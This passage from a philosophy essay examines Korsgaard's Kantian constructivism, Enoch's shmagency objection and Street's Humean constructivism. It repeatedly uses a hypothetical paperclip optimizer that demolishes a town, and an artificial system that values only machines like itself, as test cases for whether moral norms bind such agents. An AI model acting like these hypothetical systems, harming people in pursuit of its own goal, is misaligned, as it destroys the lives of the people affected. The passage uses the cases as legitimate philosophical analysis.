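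Resentment is a better basis for the argument, because most people resent being hurt and would find it hard to stop believing they are entitled to better treatment. A consistent egoist could stop believing it, though. If a neighbour kept her awake, she would dislike the noise, buy earplugs and perhaps cut off his electricity, but she wouldn't think he had any reason to be quiet for her sake. In *An Explanation of the Essential Publicity of Practical Reasons*, Ayars (2024) defends the view that reasons are public but concedes that such an egoist does not seem confused about what reasons are.

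### Interacting with others and with oneself

In another of Korsgaard's examples, a student asks to see a teacher. The teacher is busy and suggests three o'clock tomorrow, and the student agrees. Korsgaard thinks they have reasoned together and reached one decision. If reasons were private, each would have deliberated alone and announced a result, and they would have stopped when the results happened to match.

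In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard applies this picture to a single person. When Ana decides on Monday to practise on Tuesday, the decision achieves nothing unless she still treats Monday's reason as a reason on Tuesday. So she has to deal with her future self much as the teacher deals with the student, using reasons that have force for both. If reasons held only for the point of view from which someone adopted them, she could not carry out a plan. Korsgaard infers that any agent that can act already relies on public reasons, and that interaction with other people relies on them in the same way.

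One difficulty is that not everyone wants to reason with others. *The Politics of the Self* describes creatures called Anchorites, who live alone and far apart on a large planet and never cooperate or want to. An Anchorite could presumably still make plans and keep them, so it would have to share reasons with its future self. But if another Anchorite were sitting on something it needed, it could simply push the other one aside. The paperclip optimizer doesn't need to reason with the townspeople either, because its forecasts already cover everything they might do.

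The egoist can also say that reasons are public within one life and private between lives. This reflects a real difference in what an agent needs, though Korsgaard would think it arbitrary. Ana on Monday and Ana on Tuesday share one body, and she can't prepare for a concert unless she follows through on her own decisions, but she can prepare for it without Tom. If we must share reasons because action would otherwise be impossible, this explains why Ana must share them with her future self, but not why she must share them with Tom. De Maagt likewise thinks that the version of the argument in *Self-Constitution* fails.

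### The citizenship argument

Korsgaard gives another argument for claim 3 in her 1986 paper and again in "Valuing Our Humanity". De Maagt points out that this argument doesn't depend on the comparison with language. It uses a principle that the moral philosopher Alan Gewirth called the criterion of relevant similarities. If something has a property P because it has Q, and having Q is sufficient for having P, then everything else that has Q also has P. For example, if I may vote here just because I am a citizen, and you are a citizen too, I can't sensibly say that my citizenship carries the right to vote but that yours, as far as I am concerned, does not. Korsgaard thinks of humanity as a standing like citizenship, so she concludes that if Ana can make her ends worth pursuing just because she is a rational being, Tom can do the same for his.

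Korsgaard thinks that critics who ask why they couldn't value only their own humanity are treating humanity as a valuable property rather than as a standing, such as citizenship. She has some doubts about whether people can value even a property only in themselves. Sir Walter Elliot, the vain baronet in Jane Austen's *Persuasion*, is so pleased with his own good looks that he notices everyone else's and tends to like people who have them. Still, someone could conceivably prize a property only in himself, whereas no one can coherently claim a citizen's rights while denying them to other citizens.

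This is the best answer available to a Kantian, and De Maagt finds nothing wrong with the principle behind it. Whether it refutes the egoist depends on the kind of standing that rational nature gives. A voter has a claim on other people, because they have to count her vote. Ship's captains all have their authority for the same reason, and none can consistently deny that the others have it, but each has it only over her own crew. When Ana makes a rule on Monday for what she will do on Tuesday, her authority looks more like a captain's than a voter's, and the egoist can grant that Tom has the same authority over himself.

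Korsgaard thinks that we claim more than this whenever we choose an end, because we expect others not to interfere with us and to help us when we are in need. If Ana expects this of Tom as her right, she is claiming a citizen's standing and has to grant him the same. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith denies that he has any such expectation. He hopes that others won't interfere with him and is pleased when they help, but he doesn't suppose that they have a reason to help just because what he is doing makes sense. Kahn (2023), in *Korsgaard's Expanded Regress Argument*, suggests on Korsgaard's behalf that Godfrey-Smith may not have noticed everything that follows from regarding his ends as objectively good. That is a fair reply if he does regard them that way, but he hasn't overlooked anything if he thinks only that they are worth his own effort.

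So the citizenship argument needs the stronger sense of "good", in which the concert is good absolutely, and Ana doesn't have to accept that it is. In practice, nearly everyone claims a right not to be obstructed, and the argument has force against anyone who does, but not against an agent that treats interference as an obstacle to get around and never as a wrong.

De Maagt also objects that even if both steps succeed, nothing follows about how to treat people. The objection concerns Stern's version of the first step, in which valuing your humanity means thinking it important to have a life with reasons in it. People whom others threaten, imprison or enslave still act for reasons, so they keep their humanity. Killing someone does take their humanity away, but afterwards there is no agent left whose humanity one could fail to value. De Maagt concludes that the requirement to value other people's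 humanity is too trivial to rule anything out.

The point about killing proves too much. By the same reasoning, someone who shot a voter on her way to the polls would not have violated her right to vote, because the dead have no such right. We can also violate a right without destroying the standing on which it rests. Korsgaard compares force to depriving someone of his vote, and coercion and deception to tampering with his ballot. So her account of humanity as a standing does rule out a good deal, including the destruction of the town. But Stern's version concludes only that an agent must value itself as a rational agent, which doesn't establish that humanity is such a standing. A Kantian who relies on it still has to show that other people's choices can bind her. De Maagt thinks Gewirth's own theory may do better here, because it is about the means every agent needs to act.

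### Deciding for other people

Ayars gives a different argument that reasons are public. Nagel held that if you have a reason to climb Kilimanjaro, everyone else has an equally strong reason to promote your climbing it, but he later withdrew this claim. Ayars defends the weaker view that whatever gives you a reason to climb gives everyone else some reason not to interfere.

Her explanation starts from non-cognitivism, the view that judgments about what to do don't describe facts. On her version, they are decisions. To judge that I should climb is to decide, in the deliberating part of my mind, that I climb, even if weakness of will later stops me from forming the intention. To judge that you should climb is to decide that you climb. People do sometimes decide for others, odd as this sounds when we can't control each other. If a friend asks you to choose her dinner and you tell her to get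 the burrito, you have decided for her. If only one burrito is left, it would be incoherent to decide both that she gets it and that you do. Decisions have to be jointly possible because their purpose is to settle what happens.

This argument threatens egoism more seriously than the comparison with language does. If Ana judges that Tom should sleep and that she should play loudly enough to keep him awake, she has made two decisions that can't both be carried out. Ayars concludes that no one can coherently hold that everyone should do what is best for themselves, because people's interests sometimes conflict. She then extends the point to the reasons people have.

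Everyday judgments don't always fit this account. In a chess game, I may think that my opponent should take my bishop and that I should stop him if I can, and I don't seem confused in thinking both. Ayars might say that this "should" is only about how to win at chess. But an egoist could likewise say that his judgments about what other people should do are only about how they can get what they want, and that he has not decided anything on their behalf.

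Ayars herself describes an agent who can accept her account without giving anything up, the egomaniac, who thinks that everyone should do what is best for him. She finds this view silly but coherent, since all his decisions, for himself and for others, can be carried out together. The paperclip optimizer resembles the egomaniac more than the egoist. If it made judgments about other people, it would judge that everyone should do whatever produced the most paperclips, and so that the townspeople should hand over the town. It could even agree that all reasons are public, because the only reasons it would recognize are reasons to make paperclips. If reasons are public, a reason for one agent is also a reason for others, but this doesn't determine which reasons there are. To show that the optimizer must take the townspeople's ends into account, the Kantian must still show that their choices create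 reasons.

### Animals

Even if a Kantian could answer the egoist, she would still have to say which others an agent must value. Korsgaard includes animals. In *The Sources of Normativity* she describes pain as the perception of a reason. On her view, a hungry animal perceives its reason to eat, even though it doesn't know that it has one. Its cries, like a person's words, are more than noise, and she concludes that an animal can obligate us just as another person can.

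Korsgaard extends the argument for valuing ourselves to cover animals in *Fellow Creatures* (2004) and later writings. Kahn separates two versions of this extension. In the weaker version, we treat some interests that have nothing to do with our being rational, such as the interest in not suffering, as objectively good. Consistency then requires us to respect the same interest in a hen on a factory farm. In the stronger version, which appears in "Valuing Our Humanity", Ana values herself as a creature with interests and so must value every other such creature.

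Kahn objects that Ana might value her animal nature only as the animal nature of a rational being. She could then consistently care about her own pain and Tom's but not the hen's. Korsgaard replies that anyone who claimed to value animal nature only in this way would be lying or deceiving himself. She considers a person who is about to lose his rational nature and can decide now whether someone will torture him afterwards. She doubts that anyone in this position could sincerely say that the torture wouldn't matter. She also says that nothing in her argument gives us a reason to add the restriction.

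Kahn answers the first reply by reporting how his students respond to a thought experiment by Bernard Williams, in which someone will wipe your brain clean and then torture you. Williams expected people to think they should fear the torture, but only a handful of Kahn's students usually agree. Kahn grants that losing one's memories is different from losing one's reason, though he thinks losing one's reason is the greater loss. The students' responses are informal evidence, but they make it harder to claim that everyone who disagrees with Korsgaard is insincere.

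Kahn also gives a more fundamental answer. Many people care what happens to their corpses without thinking that corpses are ends in themselves. They care because the corpse is theirs. Ana may likewise dread the torture because it will happen to her, in which case her dread isn't evidence of whether she values animal nature wherever it occurs.

Finally, Kahn argues that Korsgaard's original argument does give us a reason to add the restriction. That argument traces the value of every end back to the power of rational choice, so it is natural to conclude that the kinds of interests animals have matter only when a rational being has them. This objection is persuasive against the 1986 version but has less force against her recent work, where she holds that things can be good or bad at all only because they are good or bad for creatures, rational or not. But the more she relies on that idea, the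 less her conclusion has to do with rational nature in particular.

### An agent that values only its own kind

A similar objection could apply to persons, although Kahn doesn't make it. An artificial system might value rational nature only in machines built to its own design. It protects those machines, keeps its promises to them and treats their choices as worth something. It accepts that the townspeople are rational too, but it considers theirs the wrong kind of rationality, and it demolishes the town. If Ana can value animal nature only as the animal nature of rational beings, perhaps this system can value rational nature only as the rational nature of machines like itself.

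The Kantian has a better reply here than in the case of animals, because the regress traces the value of Ana's ends to her power to choose them, and her being human plays no part in the explanation. On Kahn's reconstruction of the original argument, I don't take my capacity for rational choice to be good only as the capacity of someone who likes coffee. Being a particular kind of machine seems no more relevant than liking coffee. The system can't say that its design is valuable in itself, because that would be the realism that Korsgaard rejects. It may still be especially fond of its own kind, as parents are of their children, but if the argument is sound, that fondness doesn't cancel what it owes to everyone else.

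This reply depends on the doubtful part of claim 2, that an agent must value itself as a rational being. If the system could value itself simply as a machine of a certain design, consistency would require it to value other machines of that design and nobody else. The Kantian might ask the system to imagine discovering that it had a different design than it thought. If it would still regard its ends as worth pursuing, its supposed design was not what made them so. But the system might go on valuing its ends simply because they were its own, and Korsgaard's question about torture has the same weakness.

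Even a completely successful reply would not refute the egoist. She claims only that she and Tom each have reason to value their own rational nature, not that hers has a value his lacks. The reply would, however, apply to humans as well as machines. People who accepted Korsgaard's argument but valued rational nature only in humans would make the same mistake about a rational machine that the machine makes about the town.

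## Whether the norms of agency bind every agent

Even if a Kantian could establish the first three claims, she would still need claim 4, that the resulting norm has authority over the system, and she can't base that authority on an independent moral fact about the town. In *Self-Constitution*, Korsgaard looks for it in what it is to be an agent. This strategy, called constitutivism, grounds norms in whatever makes something an agent or an event an action.

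### The house and the agent

Korsgaard explains the idea with a house. A house is a shelter that people can live in, so anyone who knows what a house is knows one way it can be good or bad. A leaking roof makes it a worse house, and we can explain why without adding a further fact that houses ought to keep out the rain. It also makes little sense for a builder to ask why the house he is building should keep out the rain, because if he isn't trying to make something that does, he isn't building a house. Some standards don't follow from what a house is. A house that blocks the neighbours' view may be a nuisance, but that doesn't make it worse as a house.

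Korsgaard thinks action has a standard of the same kind. Some of Ana's movements, such as sneezes, are not her actions. A movement is her action only if Ana as a whole produces it, not just some impulse in her. Korsgaard infers that to act is to unify oneself into a being that can cause something, which she calls self-constitution. A person makes herself an agent only by acting, much as a giraffe stays a giraffe by eating the leaves that keep its body going.

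In Korsgaard's account, a person does this by following two principles. The hypothetical imperative requires Ana to pick up her bass if she wills to play well on Friday. The categorical imperative, in the version Korsgaard treats as most basic, requires us to act only on principles that could be universal laws. Korsgaard argues for the categorical imperative by considering an agent without it. Suppose Ana acts on whatever impulse she has at each moment and never treats one choice as bearing on another. Nothing would then distinguish her from her impulses, and she would be a mere heap of them. To be someone who chooses among them, she has to act on a principle that covers more than the present moment, such as practising in the evenings when a concert is near.

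This gives Ana a kind of law, but not yet a moral one, because a principle that covers all her own evenings is universal only across her life, and an egoist can have principles like that. To reach principles that all rational beings could share, Korsgaard relies on her claim that reasons are public, so the objections to claim 3 apply here too. Constitutivism could give the moral law its authority, but it can't supply a missing step in the argument for what the law requires.

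If that argument worked, Korsgaard could explain the law's authority without appealing to independent moral facts. The law would bind Ana because she acts, so she couldn't dismiss it as she could the rules of a club she never joined.

### Bad action

The strategy seems to prove too much, an objection philosophers call the problem of bad action. If following the categorical imperative is what makes a movement an action, then someone who breaks it hasn't acted at all, and a swindler's lie is no more an action than a sneeze is. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, describes the worry that agents could then exist only as perfect agents, which would rule out genuine criticism of them.

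A constitutivist who wants bad action to be possible should treat the norms of agency like the aim of chess, which players can pursue well or badly, rather than like the rules for moving pieces. Someone who moves a bishop straight up the board hasn't made a chess move at all. A player who carelessly leaves her queen undefended is still playing chess, but she is playing it badly, because the aim of checkmate is as much a part of the game as the rule about bishops.

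Korsgaard holds that bad action is defective action, just as a leaky house is a defective house. A swindler, like every agent, makes himself into the unified cause of his movements, but he does it badly. Following Plato, she compares a person to a city with a constitution. A city under a tyrant can still go to war, but the war is less fully the city's own than it would be under a just constitution. Similarly, a person ruled by greed can still act, but his actions are less fully his own.

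This makes wrongdoing possible, but it also means that action comes in degrees, and that the worse someone acts, the less his action belongs to him. We usually hold a poisoner who plans for months more responsible than someone who lashes out in a quarrel, yet the poisoning may be much the worse act, and would then be less fully the poisoner's own. Korsgaard can say that the poisoner is responsible for having constituted himself badly. But doing so was also an action, and presumably a bad one, so the same doubt arises about whether it was fully his.

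Some wrongdoers also seem well unified. Cohen's Mafioso masters his fear and keeps to his code for decades. Every part of the paperclip optimizer's plan for the town serves the same goal. We could find a lack of unity in either of them only if we already accepted that unity requires principles everyone could share.

The comparison with a house also leaves open how good an agent one has to be. A leaky house is still a house, so the threat of ceasing to be an agent gives no reason to improve to someone who already behaves just well enough to remain one. To say that he should do better, Korsgaard has to claim that he has reason to be a good agent and not merely an adequate one. David Enoch doubts that she can show he has reason to be an agent at all.

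### Enoch's objection

In his 2006 paper "Agency, Shmagency", Enoch is prepared to grant constitutivists whatever they say about the nature of agency. He denies that this is enough to give anyone reasons. One can set out his argument in five steps:

1. The rules that constitute an activity give someone reason to follow them only if she has reason to take part in the activity.
2. The norms of agency are rules that constitute an activity.
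3. So they give someone reason to follow them only if she has reason to be an agent.
4. They can't supply that reason themselves, because they give no reasons until it is in place.
5. So constitutivism can't be the whole account of where reasons come from.

The first premise comes from games. *The Shmagency Question* (Silverstein 2015) illustrates it with a chess player whose building is about to collapse. Advancing her rook may be the correct move in the game, but she should get out. The correctness of the move matters to her decision only if she has a reason to play.

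Enoch then imagines someone who takes the same attitude to agency. "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like," this person tells Korsgaard. If acting requires aiming at self-constitution, he is perfectly happy to be a shmagent, a being very like an agent but without that aim, and to perform "shmactions" instead of actions.

The shmagent doesn't have to think that morality is an illusion, and Enoch, who is a realist, doesn't think so either. He allows that there may be a good reason to be an agent, but it would have to be an independent reason of the kind that constitutivists hoped to do without. Korsgaard complained that realists can't tell someone facing death why she should care about the moral facts. Enoch's objection applies that complaint to her own view, because the shmagent can ask why he should care about the facts of agency.

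### Can anyone decline to be an agent?

Ferrero replies that agency is too unlike chess for the comparison to work. Agency has the largest jurisdiction of any activity, in that playing chess, giving it up and taking up draughts are all things that agents do. Agency is also closed under reflection. A player can stop playing chess to consider whether it is worth her time, but nobody can suspend agency to consider whether to be an agent, because weighing the reasons is an exercise of agency.

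He allows that agency can end, since people fall asleep and die, sometimes on purpose. But someone who takes a sleeping pill acts as an agent in taking it, because she has decided to take it and carried out her decision. He also allows that some things are wholly indifferent to the norms of agency, but they can't argue with anyone. If one of them happened to make the sounds of the shmagent's speech, this would be no more of a challenge than a parrot reciting it.

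Enoch had anticipated part of this reply by suggesting that someone who couldn't leave the game of agency might still play it half-heartedly, without accepting its aims. In Ferrero's chess example, someone playing at gunpoint may make only legal moves, but she has no interest in winning and would cheat as soon as it helped her, so she is only pretending to play. But pretending is itself intentional, so anyone who pretends to be an agent already is one.

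J. David Velleman makes a similar reply in *How We Get Along* (2009). He is a constitutivist too, but he thinks action aims at making sense of oneself, which is not itself a moral aim. When the shmagent asks whether to be an agent, Velleman asks whether the shmagent is trying to choose between two options. If so, he is already an agent. If he is doing something else, which Velleman calls making a "shmoice", we don't know what he is asking or what would count as an answer.

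These replies make it hard to imagine the shmagent as an opponent in a debate, but they apply only to the kind of agency that a debate requires. Ferrero understands agency very generally, as the capacity to respond to reasons and to ask for and give them, and he leaves open whether any substantive norms follow from it. Evan Tiffany objected in 2012 that constitutivists show that nobody can opt out of a thin kind of agency, but derive their norms from a much richer kind.

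Leffler (2019), in *New Shmagency Worries*, thinks Tiffany begs the question, because constitutivists such as Korsgaard hold that the relevant kind of agency is rich from the start. Korsgaard does hold this, but she also has to show it. Unless she has a sound argument that anyone who asks for reasons is committed to the moral law, Ferrero's reply protects only the practice of asking for reasons, and the moral law is as open to challenge as before.

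### Enoch's rejoinder

Enoch replied in "Shmagency Revisited" (2011) that his critics misunderstand the sceptic's role. He argues that she represents a difficulty in our own commitments and is not "an actual character, with a position to defend" (quoted in Leffler). The difficulty remains even if nobody could state it consistently. Enoch compares her to a philosopher who writes a paper arguing that nobody should write philosophy papers because doing so corrupts the mind. She is inconsistent, but if her argument is sound, other philosophers should still stop writing papers.

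He also denies that inescapability would help. In his view, inferring "You should do this" from "You inescapably do this" is no better than inferring it from "You actually do this". His example is a grudging patriot who can't help being moved by the flag and the national anthem. The patriot has tried and failed to stop caring about such things, and he remains fairly confident that he shouldn't care about them.

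Leffler thinks Ferrero has an answer. Ferrero claims only that nobody can stand outside the norms and demand a reason to accept them, not that inescapability makes them authoritative. This is a fair reply, but it leaves the authority of the norms unexplained. Korsgaard says that acting is our "plight" because we always have to do something, and even doing nothing is a choice. Silverstein objects that being in his office is also his plight while he is there, since he can't leave without first doing something in the office, such as standing up. It doesn't follow that he is trapped, or that there is anything wrong with asking whether he should stay.

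### Reasons without a reason to be an agent

Silverstein defends constitutivism in a different way. He points out that people often ask whether to go on being agents, as when they consider a nap, a general anaesthetic or a third martini. He thinks the norms of agency determine the answer because the people asking are agents, and that those norms keep their authority even if the answer is to stop. If all action aimed at pleasure, and people enjoyed themselves most when they weren't pursuing it, they would have reason to stop deliberating for a while, and that reason would come from the aim they were setting aside.

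Silverstein denies, however, that a shmagent faces any question about whether to become an agent. On his view, a being has reasons to act only if it can reason its way to acting. Squirrels do many things, but none of them for reasons, so it makes no sense to ask what reasons they have. He adds that Enoch can't create a new class of reasons by introducing the word "shmaction". Someone could just as easily say that rocks perform "ractions", and this wouldn't raise any question about which ractions they ought to perform.

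Hille Paakkunainen thinks both sides have given too much importance to who can ask the question. A being that never acted might still enjoy theory, follow Enoch's argument, and wonder whether agents have any reason to be agents. Nor do the norms of agency settle a question just because an agent asks it. Suppose that, because of a bet, a chess player is likely to lose her home unless she loses the game. She then has a reason to choose moves that are bad by the standards of chess.

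Paakkunainen argues that none of this threatens constitutivism, because constitutivists don't need a reason to be an agent. A ball is round because of how its particles are arranged, and the particles don't have to be round. Similarly, facts about agency might explain why Ana has a reason to practise without being reasons themselves or depending on any earlier reason. An earlier reason wouldn't help anyway. If it came from the nature of agency, constitutivists would have to explain it like all the others, and if it came from anywhere else, they would have abandoned their theory.

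This is the best reply to Enoch's original argument, because it challenges the first premise directly. Some constitutive rules, such as those of games, give reasons only to people who already have a reason to take part, but it doesn't follow that all constitutive norms do. Silverstein reports that Enoch himself allows for another kind of explanation, on which to be a reason is just to be suitably related to the aim of action.

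Constitutivists still have to explain why being good at agency is different from being good at theft. A good jewel thief weighs alarms and exits well, but it doesn't follow that she has reason to take the jewels. Paakkunainen sketches an answer in which reasons are the considerations that good deliberation takes into account, and good deliberation might simply be deliberation that meets the standards of agency. The evidence for this would be a close match between those standards, worked out independently, and our firmest judgments about what people have reason to do. Korsgaard's standards might pass that test, since most people judge that there is reason not to destroy a town. But she would first have to derive such a standard from agency without assuming it.

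Paakkunainen's reply would also deprive Korsgaard of one of her main objections to realism. She wanted an answer that leaves nothing further to ask. But if constitutivists may leave "Why be an agent?" unanswered because reasons don't need another reason behind them, realists can say the same about "Why care about the moral facts?"

### Leffler's Martians

In the debate so far, a shmagent has been either a debater who turns out to be an agent or something like a squirrel. Leffler imagines shmagents as clever as we are. He begins by restating Enoch's objection. If constitutivism is true, we can't lack the features of agency that explain our reasons. But it is possible to lack them and still have reasons, so constitutivism is false.

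To support the second premise, he describes Martians whose behaviour comes from their beliefs and desires. Principles that could be universal laws play no part in their psychology, so they are not agents by Korsgaard's standard. He also describes Saturnians, who have single mental states that both represent how things are and move them to respond. Yet both groups are intelligent and well informed, and they weigh considerations against each other and reach conclusions about what to do.

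Suppose one of the Martians sees a crack in the hull of her ship. She weighs the danger of staying against the value of the cargo she would lose, and decides to leave. On Korsgaard's account, the crack gives her no reason to leave, because she isn't an agent. That is hard to believe, since the same crack would give Ana a reason to leave, and the two would think about it in much the same way.

Our inability to escape agency doesn't answer this objection. Leffler accepts that someone who is already an agent can't reason her way out of being one, and that it may be psychologically impossible for us to become like the Martians. But the Martian was never an agent in Korsgaard's sense, so she has nothing to escape. Ferrero's argument shows that Ana can't question the norms of agency without relying on them, but not that everyone who can wonder what to do relies on the same norms.

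The Martian's case also matters for what we should believe about Ana. Constitutivists aim to explain what it is to have a reason. If their theory explains Ana's reason to leave the ship but not the Martian's, there is probably a better explanation that covers both, and it may be the right one for Ana too.

A constitutivist could reply that the Martians have a different kind of reason. Korsgaard says something similar about animals, whose instincts serve as their principles. Leffler thinks this is plausible for animals but not for the Martians, whom we can imagine to be as sophisticated as we like.

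She could also deny that such Martians are possible. To weigh the crack against the cargo, the Martian must take similar cracks to count in favour of leaving on other occasions, and that already looks like acting on a principle. Silverstein makes a related complaint about Enoch, who promises to grant the constitutivist's account of agency but then supposes that something could lack agency's defining features and still be very similar to an agent. The same complaint applies to Leffler, who stipulates that the Martians are sophisticated without showing that beliefs and desires alone could make them so.

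But this reply helps Korsgaard less than it seems to. If deliberating commits the Martian only to treating similar cracks alike, she is an agent after all, but any egoist could accept her principle. If being an agent requires more than that, such as principles that everyone could share, we still need an argument that nobody could deliberate without them.

Other philosophers defend agency by appealing to its value. Leffler (2024), in *Rationality, Shmationality*, finds versions of this defence in the work of Michael Smith and Michael Bratman. On this defence, if being a certain kind of agent is valuable, so is following the norms that make one that kind of agent. Leffler replies that agency would have to serve the value in question better than every close alternative does. Suppose that the value is happiness, that a murderer comes to your door every Tuesday to ask whether your friend is inside,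 and that the categorical imperative forbids you to lie to him. A shmagent who followed the categorical imperative every day except Tuesday would bring about more happiness than an agent who always followed it. This defence is also hard to reconcile with Korsgaard's project, since a constructivist can't simply assume that agency is valuable.

Leffler extends both objections to norms of coherence, including the norm against intending an end without intending the means one believes necessary to it. He imagines beings who observe this norm except at two o'clock on Tuesday mornings. It would be very hard to tell them apart from ordinary planners, but if the unrestricted norm constitutes agency, they are not agents and the norm has no authority over them. This could be a problem even for constructivists like Street, who claim much less than Korsgaard about what valuing as such involves. But a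 being that never took the means to anything could hardly have ends at all, so there is a limit to how far anyone could depart from this norm. There seems to be no such limit for the categorical imperative, since the egoist and the Martian both have ends and pursue them effectively.

### How far the authority extends

The surviving replies establish the most about beings like Ana, who ask for reasons and give them. Some norms may be indispensable to this practice, and if so, she can't question them without relying on them. If Paakkunainen is right, those norms can also give Ana reasons even if she has no prior reason to be an agent. They plausibly include some version of the requirement to take the means to her ends, and perhaps a requirement to treat similar cases alike unless something distinguishes them. The Mafioso is probably subject to them too, but he can satisfy both requirements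 and still commit his crimes. Whether the norms also protect Tom or the townspeople depends on claims 2 and 3, and none of the replies to Enoch supports those claims.

Korsgaard's account shows much less about beings who deliberate but lack the features from which she derives the moral law. She could say that they have no reasons, and so make no mistake of reason whatever they do. Or she could say that they have reasons from some other source, but then agency as she describes it is not the source of all reasons. Either way, if the paperclip optimizer were such a being, she would not have shown that it makes a mistake in destroying the town.

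## Humean constructivism: reasons that depend on what an agent already values

Both an egoist and Cohen's Mafioso can take the means to their ends and treat similar cases alike. Korsgaard concludes that the argument for valuing persons needs another step, but Sharon Street thinks no such step is available. Street agrees that reasons come from the standpoint of agents and that valuing has its own rules. But she thinks those rules only determine which other values follow from the ones an agent already has, so an agent that starts with no concern for persons may never have a reason to acquire any.

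### Valuing and what follows from it

In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, Street (2010) characterizes constructivism by what follows from the practical standpoint. She rejects the common description of it as the view that right answers are whatever a certain procedure yields. A creature can have a practical standpoint whatever it values, so a saint and a gangster both have one.

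Street treats valuing something as the same attitude as judging that one has reason to pursue it, but she distinguishes it from desiring. In "Coming to Terms with Contingency" (2012) she argues that desire is less disciplined than valuing. If Ana wants to be fit and knows that she won't be unless she exercises, she may still have no desire at all to exercise. But if she values being fit and has the same fact clearly in mind, she must see some reason to exercise, even if she doesn't do it. Valuing also covers a wider range of experience than desiring, including the sense that one owes a friend a favor, whereas a craving for peanuts need not involve anything like that.

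Street's account has two main rules. The first is that nobody can judge both that she has a reason to do something and that she has no reason to do it. The second is that anyone who judges that she has conclusive reason to pursue an end must see some reason to take what she knows to be the necessary means. *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (Greif, 2025) illustrates the second rule with a man called Joe, who breaks it. Joe says that he absolutely must get home before midnight and knows that only the last train will get him there, but he says that he has no reason whatever to catch it.

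Street thinks Joe hasn't made a judgment at all, so he hasn't violated a norm. In the same way, someone without children isn't a bad parent, because they aren't a parent. Her rules therefore resemble the rules for moving chess pieces more than the aim of winning. She has to treat them this way because norms that held whatever anyone valued would be the kind of independent normative fact she denies.

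If Joe hasn't heard about the train, he can make a genuine judgment and still be wrong about his reasons. By judging that he has conclusive reason to get home, Street says, he has implicitly judged that he has reason to take the means, whatever they turn out to be. So he has a reason to catch the last train, although he doesn't know it. Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, quotes her general definition, on which a fact is a reason for an agent to do something if the judgment that it is one "withstands scrutiny" from the standpoint of the agent's other judgments about reasons. In principle, then, one could find out what reasons an agent has in four steps:

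1. List everything the agent values and how deeply it values each thing.
2. Add all the non-normative facts, including those the agent doesn't know.
3. Work out what else the agent must value, given these facts, if it is to count as valuing the things on the list.
4. Where the results conflict, keep those that follow from the deeper values.

Nobody has to go through these steps for the agent to have the reasons. The relation of "following" in the third step has caused some difficulty. In *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, Schwartz and Velasco (2018) try to improve on Street's informal account of it with a semantics for "ought" on which an agent's practical commitments make normative claims true.

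### How an agent can be wrong about its own reasons

Street imagines a simple organism that values only its own survival. It finds a poisonous plant and judges that it should eat it. This judgment is wrong because the plant would kill the organism, so its own value gives it a reason not to eat the plant. A second organism, which values only its own death, would have a reason to eat the same plant. Neither organism is wrong to value what it does, because neither has another value by which to criticize it.

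People have many values, so they can go wrong in more ways. Suppose Ana's wrist aches the evening before a concert. She values playing well at it more than anything else at stake this week, and she judges that she should practise for three hours. She doesn't know that a tendon in her wrist is inflamed and that three more hours would leave her unable to hold down a string. It follows from her own values and the facts that she has conclusive reason to rest. Her judgment is sincere but false, and it would be false even if nobody ever found out about the tendon.

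Ana might also be wrong about a value. Suppose an old teacher taught her that a serious musician never misses a day, and she came to value daily practice for its own sake, though much less than being able to play for the rest of her life. If practising every day would ruin her wrist, her judgment that she should do so fails when she tests it against what she values more deeply. So under Humean constructivism, Ana can be mistaken about what is right for her, but every correction starts from something she already values. If she cared about nothing that an injured wrist would threaten, and didn't mind the pain, she would have no reason to rest.

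Greif doubts that Street can justify giving priority to deeper values. In one example, Joe values both his long-term health and the pleasure of smoking. He concludes that he should stop smoking if he starts from health, but that he can do without a long life if he starts from smoking. Street says he should start from the value he holds most strongly, because it is more fully his own. Greif argues that if Joe started from the weaker value, he would still be valuing something, even if he were doing it badly. Street's priority rule would then not be part of what valuing is, and she would have assumed a substantive norm after all.

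Street could answer that to value health more than smoking is partly to think that health should win when the two conflict. A smoker who lights up while thinking he ought to quit still thinks health should win. But one who calmly judged that smoking should win every time would not value his health more, even if he said he did. This reply works for the strength of a value, but Levy reports in *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* that Street also counts a judgment as more deeply one's own if it supports, and draws support from, many of one's other judgments. It is less obvious that someone who sided with an intense but isolated passion would fail to count as valuing.

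### Why nothing about persons follows

Street argues against the Kantian that a claim such as "if you are an agent, you must value your humanity" is ambiguous. The "must" might express a substantive reason that holds independently of what anyone values, but then the Kantian has become a realist. Or it might express a conceptual truth, like the truth that a parent must have a child. Then someone who didn't value her humanity would not be an agent, but it wouldn't follow that she had a reason to value it.

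Street objects to the step from what agency requires to what an agent has reason to do. Her objection resembles Enoch's, but she doesn't ask for a reason to be an agent. Her own theory derives reasons from what agents value without first giving them a reason to value anything.

A Kantian can reply that Street takes a similar step. She holds that Joe implicitly values catching a train he has never heard of, because that is part of valuing getting home. If valuing a concert likewise included valuing one's own humanity, that value would be as much Ana's as any other she holds. Some Kantians go further and argue that the means-end rule alone yields reasons that every agent has. So the ambiguity doesn't settle the dispute, which depends on whether valuing includes any substantive value of this kind.

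Street thinks valuing as such has no moral content, and she finds a fault in Korsgaard's argument that it does. If Ana keeps some of her values while she asks why she should live by any of her practical identities, the answer depends on which values she keeps. If she sets them all aside at once, nothing is left to make any answer correct. Her question is then like asking whether a tower is taller without saying what it is being compared with. This is a persuasive objection to the regress of identities, and it fits Stern's example of the son who sees no reason to question his love for his mother. But it doesn't prove that no other argument could show that valuing as such has moral content.

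Street makes one exception, though it isn't a moral one. According to Guardo, she has claimed that every possible standpoint entails the truth of constructivism itself. Her argument for this, the Darwinian Dilemma, starts from the premise that natural selection strongly influenced what people value. If there are moral facts independent of us, either natural selection shaped our values independently of those facts or it favored ancestors who could detect them. In the first case, our values could match the facts only by luck, so most of them are probably wrong. The second is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks a simpler one explains our values better, namely that ancestors who valued things like their children's survival left more descendants. She concludes that a realist has conclusive reason to become a constructivist.

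Guardo objects that this argument depends on norms about belief, such as preferring hypotheses that are simpler and explain more. Street is a constructivist about reasons for belief too, so on her view these norms can apply only to thinkers whose standpoints include or entail them. Guardo imagines someone who makes an exception to them for conclusions that would leave her severely depressed. Though peculiar, she still has beliefs, and the argument may give her no reason to abandon realism. If Guardo is right, Street's theory has no universal conclusions. He thinks this does little harm to Street's position, because actual realists accept these norms. This disagreement hardly matters to the dispute about persons, since an agent could accept constructivism and still torture people.

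### The ideally coherent Caligula

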